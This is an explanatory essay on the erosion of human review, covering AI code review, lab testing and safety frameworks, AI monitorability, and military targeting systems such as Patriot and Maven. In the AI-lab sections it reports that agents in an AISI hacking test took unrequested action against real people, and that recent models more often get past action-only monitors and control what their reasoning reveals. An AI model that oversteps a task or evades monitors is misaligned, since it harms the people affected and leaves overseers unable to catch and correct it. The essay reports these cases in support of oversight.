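The share of code changes that people reviewed fell by 21 percentage points, even though they reviewed more code than before. For every 100 changes made in early 2025, 310 were made a year later. People reviewed about 89 of the first 100 and about 211 of the later 310, and the number that nobody but the author had examined rose from about 11 to 99. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so there were roughly twice as many changes per reviewer.

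Most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while their silent approvals doubled. A reviewer may approve silently after reading a change carefully and finding nothing wrong, or after only glancing at it, and the two look the same in the company's records.

The catch rate is therefore unknown, but errors did not obviously surge. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss hard-to-maintain code and unnoticed defects. A security hole, for example, can exist for years before anyone exploits it.

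The pressure here came from a manager's target, and the company was unusually keen on AI, so the figures are not an estimate for AI laboratories, but they show how quickly human review coverage can fall without an emergency. The decline resembles Rasmussen's drift, in which workload pushes people towards quicker methods, although management presumably installed the AI reviewers on purpose.

### What "human involvement" counts

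In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its new model published in October, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. This figure and the 68% at the software company measure different things, because He and colleagues counted changes that someone other than the author had reviewed, while Google DeepMind counted changes that a person had helped to make. An engineer who tells an AI agent what to build has steered the work even if no colleague reads the result, and a person might review line by line a change that an agent made alone. The 88% figure therefore doesn't show what share of changes anyone reviewed, either among those a person helped to make or among the rest.

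Google DeepMind also found no significant overall acceleration of its research. A month later, its research chief said AI agents now control part of the laboratory's computing budget and choose some of the experiments for the next Gemini model, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute*. The laboratory has not disclosed how much of the budget the agents control.

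At other companies, the work has moved to AI faster. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), by the directors of the institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, discusses this shift. A German blog post, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), summarises the companies' figures. Anthropic says AI leads 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI says each of its researchers directs almost six eight-hour days of agents' work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year.

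The OpenAI figure implies a limit on how closely anyone can supervise agents. A researcher who did nothing but check their work could have spent two hours on each hour of it in January, but only ten minutes by November. Ten minutes may be enough for a routine experiment with a clear result but much too little for a long program with a subtle flaw.

### Less time for testers

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test its most powerful models from months to days. Testers had about six months with GPT-4, released in 2023. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Software can run far more test questions per day than people can. But a GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into the work, and running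 familiar questions faster might not have revealed them.

Outsiders have also had trouble finding out whether anyone independent tested a model. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's first safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, published on 16 April 2025, did not mention outside testing. Twelve days later the company added that "third party external testers" had been involved, but neither that version nor the technical reports it published up to June named them. By October 2026 Google's reporting had changed. The *Gemini 4 Argon* report has separate sections on independent testing for weapons-related risks, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation.

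Outside tests of AI models are hard to arrange because a company that sees the questions in advance can prepare for them, and one that hands over its model risks theft. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which both sides approved the code that would run in a protected area of Google's computers, then put the encrypted questions and model there. Only the evaluator, a research institute called AVERI, could decrypt and grade the answers. The trial used a small, older Gemini model and a standard set of safety prompts, so it showed that the method works but revealed little about the newest models.

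One outside check was partly paused and could mostly resume within about two months. During an AISI test of hacking skills, AI agents took sustained action against real people that the task didn't call for. AISI reported the incident in August 2026 and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute promised to tighten limits on internet access, add live monitoring, and review how it designs its tests before resuming. By 1 October it could resume most of the work.

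AISI had advantages that the American armed services lacked when they tried to return to competitive bidding in 1948. Its testers still had their jobs, it had written down the conditions for ending the pause, and testing is its purpose. It also faced no commercial pressure to keep testing paused. The episode is encouraging about checks run by an independent body, but much less so about checks that a company must pay for when its rivals could gain if it slowed down.

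### When a rival goes ahead

Safety frameworks give executives criteria for when a model needs stronger safeguards. Some also cover what happens if a competitor releases a model without such safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to lower its own requirements for a kind of risk if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

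Anthropic's policy had a similar provision in 2025. It allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without comparable ones, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk. Anthropic would also acknowledge that total risk and press the American government to regulate. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Time magazine reported that it had dropped its central promise not to train more powerful models unless adequate safeguards were already in place. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. According to Time, the company would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

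Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was the least specific. It presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and said that the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

| Framework | What depends on rivals | Duty to disclose | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards may fall, but must stay above the rival's | Must announce the change | None |
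| Anthropic, 2025 | Safeguards may fall | Must acknowledge the overall risk | None |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Promise to delay applies only if it leads | Regular public risk reports | None |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Adoption of the safeguards themselves | None in the provision | None |

The argument for these provisions is reasonable. If a dangerous tool is already freely available, one more company's restrictions prevent little harm, and a careful developer that falls far behind loses its influence. But each company decides for itself whether a rival's conduct triggers the provision. OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's prevents a full race to the bottom, but the minimum still depends on what the least careful competitor does.

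None of the relaxations would end automatically. If OpenAI lowered a safeguard because of a competitor and that competitor then became safer, the provision would not oblige OpenAI to restore it. An expiry date would be easy to add. For example, a relaxation could lapse after six months unless executives publicly confirmed that the rival was still unsafe.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly makes up for the weak disclosure duties. It requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But a company can use a provision already in the framework without changing the text, and outsiders then depend on the company's own promise to announce that it has done so.

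It is also unclear how much scrutiny a sign-off involves. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) cites a call by international scientists that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, but notes that nobody has settled what would make such approval meaningful. The person approving also works for the company that wants the launch, much like the Boeing employees who certified aircraft for the regulator. The companies also set their own thresholds. OpenAI has placed its GPT-6.2 Astra model in its "High" category for AI self-improvement, ai-monitor reports. Google says Gemini 4 Argon has reached neither of its thresholds for automated AI research, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. The difference may lie in the models or only in the companies' definitions.

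### A delay and a waiting period

In November 2026, by contrast, Anthropic postponed the training of its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation. Anthropic delayed the first and largest stage of training by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's files and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

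A company that leads its rivals by three months loses half its lead to a six-week delay and about 15% to a two-week test. If every rival also had to test for two weeks, the lead would stay the same, so a company might sincerely want a check and still not adopt it alone.

Amodei also proposes a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day version. The wait gives people time to find a problem before the model's work becomes part of its successor, but it is not in itself a human check, because nobody has to examine anything before it ends.

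*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives median estimates of what these measures would achieve, from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| One six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait, kept throughout | Full automation of AI research about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
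| 60- to 90-day wait, from January 2027 | The same milestones about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

The training delay has a small effect because it happens only once and research continues in the meantime, whereas the wait applies to each new model. The estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait generously assume that it covers every small improvement. Lifland himself thinks the six-week result is slightly too low. His group also wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, including a pause in AI research as soon as possible.

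Besides briefly postponing dangerous abilities, the delay could improve security. Anthropic said it wanted better security before training began, and six weeks of work on that could be worthwhile even if the model arrives only days later than it otherwise would have. Outsiders cannot yet judge whether the work succeeded.

Anthropic restored a check in practice without restoring it in its written rules. In February the company weakened its written promise to stop, and in November it chose to delay training. The delay is to its credit, but it was the chief executive's voluntary decision, and he or his successor could decline to repeat it. Amodei seems to accept this, since he wants legislation to require risk assessments, independent testing and the waiting period. He also wants the government to be able to block dangerous training and releases. Another of his proposals is already in use at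 Anthropic, where embedded outside evaluators with roughly the access of an employee have begun work.

### Rules for every developer

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, suggested that developers agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). This would give competitors a shared sign-off, which the existing frameworks lack.

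It is hard to decide what to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. If a model typically gives the word that comes next a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Anthropic still published its own scores and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea.

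Many employees want common rules too. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports in his newsletter that about 1,337 people at AI companies, including chief scientists and founders, have asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. The request does not bind their employers, but people who know how the checks work have rarely asked in such numbers for limits on their own industry.

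So far the binding rules have come from states. California's law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. Before releasing a model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators took part, a rule that would have applied to a case like Gemini 2.5 Pro. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must report critical incidents within 72 hours, and fines for a first violation reach $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is less than one day's revenue for any company covered, so the publicity from a violation may deter developers more than the fine.

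Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor can find out whether the people who were supposed to approve a model did so, which a published framework cannot establish. But if auditors judge a company against its own framework, it could relax the framework and still pass. Boeing's history also suggests caution about audits that mainly examine paperwork.

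A federal law could weaken these rules by overriding them. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei says any federal law should set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas. He also opposes letting companies escape liability for harm merely because they complied with a safety law.

### Whether the older cases apply

Nobody will declare an end to competition in AI, so a waiver of human review can't be set to expire with it, as a pandemic waiver could. The closest precedents are therefore checks that weakened in ordinary times, such as bidding for military contracts after the Korean War and the review of social media posts. In both cases, the organisations gave better or more complicated technology as a reason for not restoring the check, and the reason was partly true. The British rule on couriers is a more hopeful precedent, because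 it extended the same duty to the companies that had been able to skip it.

AI companies can reasonably reply that an old check may not be worth restoring. The reasons for having witnesses to a will have changed little since 1837, whereas this year's AI model may make far fewer coding mistakes than last year's. In the restart-cost model, fewer errors mean fewer losses for a reviewer to prevent, and the software company's flat rate of undone changes fits that argument. But the size of the losses matters as much as their number. If errors become ten times rarer while agents gain enough access for each one to do ten times the damage, a reviewer who catches the same share of them will prevent as much harm as before.

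Companies can also recheck old work in a way that most of the older institutions could not. They keep every version of their code, and a future AI tool could review all of it cheaply. But the review would come too late if a flaw had already let someone steal a model, or if a fault introduced during one model's training had passed to later models.

The evidence on monitoring weakens the companies' case further. About 30,000 agents work at the same time on Anthropic's internal platform, according to ai-monitor, so people could not watch each one. The usual solution is a monitor, often another AI model, which reads an agent's actions and its written reasoning. As AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains, it can trigger automatic safeguards or call in a person. The human check then works only on what the monitor flags:

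harmful actions people stop = total × share flagged × share of flagged actions stopped.

If the monitor flags 80% of harmful actions and reviewers stop 90% of those, reviewers stop 72% of all harmful actions. If newer agents are harder to follow and the monitor flags only 50%, that share falls to 45%. Reviewers would still stop 90% of the actions that reached them, so their own records would not show the decline.

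AISI has found such changes in its tests of new models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. When researchers told models to break out of weakly protected simulated environments, recent ones more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI's researchers say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected.

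AISI did not study whether companies can rebuild a check after dropping it, so what follows is an inference. A reviewer who returned in 2028 might find fewer readable records than one who worked in 2025, and would have missed three years of changes to the systems. Restarting review would then take more work the longer a company waited, and reviewers would catch a smaller share of problems even after it resumed. Better tools for looking inside models could reverse this, but AISI says that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

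Competition may also put a company that keeps restrictions at a disadvantage, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests. But staying able to restart a check need not take much of reviewers' time. At the software company, each active developer was producing about 44 changes a month by April 2026. Having people fully review a random 5% of those changes would require about two careful reviews per developer each month, and a typical reviewer there was already commenting on three.

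## Human approval in military uses of AI

An air-defence operator who stops to check may lose the people she is protecting, a far greater loss than the few weeks a company might lose to a rival. Armed forces therefore began automating some decisions to fire decades before today's AI models existed. In 2003 one automated system, the American Patriot, shot down two allied aircraft, and investigators have since worked out much of what went wrong.

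### The Patriot batteries of 2003

A Patriot battery tracks flying objects by radar. Its software classifies each object and can recommend launching an interceptor or launch one itself. During the invasion of Iraq, the batteries were meant to stop ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. On 23 March a battery mistook a returning British Tornado for an anti-radiation missile and shot it down, killing both crew. On 2 April Patriots mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

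A person approved the shot at the Tornado. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They could see the object's speed and course on a screen, and they could send a radio query that friendly aircraft answer in code. The Tornado did not answer, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived, so nobody with a wider view of the sky could easily correct the crew. The crew had the authority to hold fire, but almost all their information came from the machine.

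By April the batteries were keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the precaution failed when a false missile track appeared and headquarters ordered the launchers made ready. Headquarters meant only to prepare for a shot, but the launchers fired because the software was in automatic mode.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. The system ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust its software. This approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the nine missiles flew among some 41,000 allied flights. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms,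 almost a third of the total.

The board also found that the coded radio query worked very poorly. Training exercises had often exposed the problem, and the board was puzzled that it had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the operators had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

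The board recommended giving operators more control over the system's major actions, which would require new software, displays and training. It also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. Training seems to have been the hardest part. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army still did not give operators the expertise to supervise the system properly.

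### From detection to strike

A Patriot crew may have a minute for the whole process, but a planned air strike normally goes through several steps over days:

1. *Find.* Analysts or software spot a possible target in satellite images, drone video or intercepted signals.
2. *Develop.* Analysts work out what the place is and who uses it, and enter it in a database.
3. *Validate.* Other staff check the evidence, whether the target is lawful, and whether it is on a list of protected sites such as schools and hospitals.
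4. *Plan.* Staff choose a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians.
5. *Approve.* A commander with the necessary authority accepts or rejects the strike.
6. *Strike.* A crew launches the weapon, and may be able to call it off if something has changed.
7. *Assess.* Analysts examine the result.

The commander's approval in the fifth step is the most visible human check, but commanders rarely study the original images and depend on the people who did the second and third steps. A 230-page Pentagon manual covers how those people should identify and approve targets. It warns that a lack of "due diligence" can have strategic consequences, according to *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016).

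Software can take over much of the first four steps without changing the fifth. The law makes commanders responsible for their targeting decisions but does not explicitly limit where in the process they may use AI, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ.

### What US policy requires

The governing US policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgment by deciding when and where to switch on a weapon that then finds its own targets. The policy therefore does not require a human decision before every strike, although many people believe it does.

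The directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the military puts them into service, but these officials do not approve each strike.

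Some autonomous weapons do not need this senior review. One exemption covers weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden attacks, if they fire at objects rather than people and an operator can intervene. A system like Patriot would probably qualify. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", and the directive sets no end date for such a waiver.

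Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that some weapons able to act autonomously are in service as semi-autonomous weapons only because of policy. The military could therefore remove the human check without rebuilding them, although the directive requires new approval first.

The wording about human judgment in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons has not changed since the first version in 2012, and it has been central to the American position at the United Nations, according to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank. The Pentagon interprets the wording broadly. Craig Martell, then its AI chief, told The Washington Times (2024) that he did not think a human could be in the loop for every autonomous decision.

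On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no updated text appears to have been published. *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Officials could use the yearly reviews to tighten or loosen the rules.

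The directive also covers only weapons. It does not count software that recommends targets to a person as a weapon, so such software does not need the senior review, even if the person accepts nearly all its recommendations. A House proposal would require Pentagon guidelines for AI that helps to develop targets or recommends attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The proposal was part of the annual defence bill, which Congress was still considering in early December.

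### A thousand targets in a day

Software of this kind played a large part in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines images and other intelligence, suggests targets and helps staff match weapons to them. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls this a pace that humans alone could not achieve.

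The time for checking each target depends on how many people share the work. The US military has not published its staffing for that day, so the figures below are only an illustration. An earlier study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides two plausible extremes. It found that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises, could match the targeting work of about 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war with about 20. If each person works 12 hours, then

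staff time per target = number of staff × 12 hours ÷ 1,000 targets.

| Assumed staffing | Staff time per target |
|---|---|
| One approving post, filled around the clock | 1.4 minutes |
| 20 people | 14 minutes |
| 200 people | 2.4 hours |
| 2,000 people | 24 hours |

Everyone who handles a target shares this time. With 20 staff, an analyst, a lawyer and a planner would each get less than five minutes per target, even if they did nothing else all day.

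The calculation assumes that people did all the checking on the day of the strikes. Planners had probably prepared many of the targets weeks or months earlier, when there was more time, so the true checking time could be much longer. But an early check can go out of date, and someone then has to check again shortly before the strike. The short times in the table apply to that second check.

### The school in Minab

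On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. 95.5 WSB's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) called the attack the deadliest reported strike of the war.

The fullest account of the strike's cause comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, which relied on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration, summarises the investigation. The title overstates the findings, because the officials named too much reliance on AI as one of four contributing factors, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts. Newsweek adds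 that officials had ignored warnings.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Both Palantir and the officials could be right. If the database still listed the school as a military site, software that passed the entry on worked as designed. The fault would then lie with whoever failed to update the entry and whoever approved the strike without a recent image. But a system that makes old entries look as reliable as new ones, or encourages staff to skip a step, contributes to the error even when it works as designed.

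Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. CBS News could not verify whether the military had used Claude in the Minab strike. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

The Pentagon began an independent investigation of the Iran school strike in March and interviewed service members involved. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the Pentagon put off a separate intelligence review. Members of Congress demanded the investigation's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike.

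The public therefore doesn't know how old the images were, whether Maven displayed their date, who validated the target, or how long that person spent on it. Those facts would help distinguish between the explanations. If an analyst had an hour and a current image and still passed the school, the problem was how reliably reviewers catch errors. No one had really checked the target if nobody had looked at the site since the database entry was made. Until the Pentagon publishes those facts, any judgment of how much AI was to blame rests on anonymous testimony from officials who may have colleagues or budgets to protect.

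### Fewer people looking for civilians

The staff cuts Bloomberg described affected people whose job was to prevent civilian deaths. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon set up a centre for civilian protection and placed specialists with its commands. They helped map where civilians were and investigated strikes that went wrong. Congress wrote the centre into law in 2022.

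These specialists generally could not stop a strike, so their work was not itself a human check. They gave the people who could stop one information that a list of military targets leaves out. The administration cut the staff in 2025, but the law remained. This resembles the checks that survive in the rules but not in practice. In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego asked whether the Pentagon's new group for autonomous warfare had anyone dedicated to this work (Gallego (2026)).

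The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 made other checks easier to skip by creating a board that can waive internal requirements not set by statute, in areas such as testing and certification. The strategy argued that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". It did not set a general end date for the waivers.

### The dispute over Anthropic's limits

The same strategy required AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its bans on using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In response, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems.

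The company's limit on autonomous weapons was stricter than government policy, since Directive 3000.09 allows such weapons after review. The government's objection is serious, because voters can remove a president but not a company's executives, and a commander needs to know that software will keep working during a war. But a contract term was one of the few conditions on military AI that officials could not waive by themselves. It was also a weak substitute for a check, because a supplier does not see individual strikes and cannot stop them.

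Two courts have divided over the Pentagon's response, but neither case settles whether a person must approve a strike. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

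### Rules between states

Countries disagree about the role a human should have. The United States refers to appropriate human judgment. The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares this with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and with the "meaningful human control" that 42 states supported in a joint statement in September 2025. The American wording can cover a commander who only switches a weapon on, whereas "control" suggests that someone can still intervene after that.

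On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start drafting international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write a text. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments left open whether the text would be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. The rules may not cover software like Maven, which leaves the launch to a person, unless the drafters extend them beyond weapons.

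Of the American changes, only one kind of exception has a fixed maximum length.

| Measure | End date |
|---|---|
| Urgent-need waiver of the weapons review | None in the directive |
| Waivers under the January 2026 AI strategy | No general date |
| Cuts to civilian-protection staff | None |
| "Any lawful use" contract terms | None in the policy |
| Continued contracts with companies that break the June memorandum's policies | One year at most for each exception |

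The White House memorandum also requires agency heads to report each of these contract exceptions within 30 days. Leniency towards suppliers therefore has an expiry date and must be reported. The published rules set no similar expiry date for waivers of the weapons review, although the government could have used the same drafting for both.

### Speed and nominal approval

The military case for speed is strongest in air defence, where waiting can mean being hit. Speed also matters when targeting mobile missile launchers, which may drive away while staff deliberate. Faster staff work can help even when no one is under fire. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* argues that, with AI, the military could shorten its 72-hour cycle for planning daily air sorties and use fewer people, while maintaining quality and human judgment. If so, staff could spend the time saved on doubtful cases.

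Officers also worry about their opponents. Retired general Ross Coffman told Schogol, a reporter at Task & Purpose, that adversaries were developing weapons that detect movement and fire automatically. He gave no evidence in that remark, but a force that waits for human approval to fire could lose to one that doesn't. Armed forces therefore have the same reason as competing AI companies to drop a check.

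One objection to relying on human approval is that a person without the time or information to disagree is not checking anything. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the Pentagon should require meaningful human control. If a commander approves or rejects each of 1,000 proposed targets but catches only one of the ten mistakes among them, nine wrong targets are still struck, and the records show that a human approved each one. Automation bias makes such a low catch rate more likely.

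A better design would match the check to the target. A missile in flight allows about a minute, so human decisions are more useful earlier, when setting which objects the battery may fire at automatically and which areas are safe for friendly aircraft. For a moving launcher, a reviewer may have several minutes and a live video feed. A building does not move, so staff can check its status again before the strike. A surprise attack may require hitting hundreds of buildings at once, but staff can still look at new pictures of them the day before.

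Commanders could also test human approval by planting errors, as airports do with baggage screeners. In exercises, trainers could add schools still labeled as military sites to the target list and count how many the staff remove. They could run the test at 50 targets a day and again at 1,000, with the same staff. If the share removed fell sharply at the higher pace, commanders would know before a war how fast the staff could review targets without approval becoming a formality.
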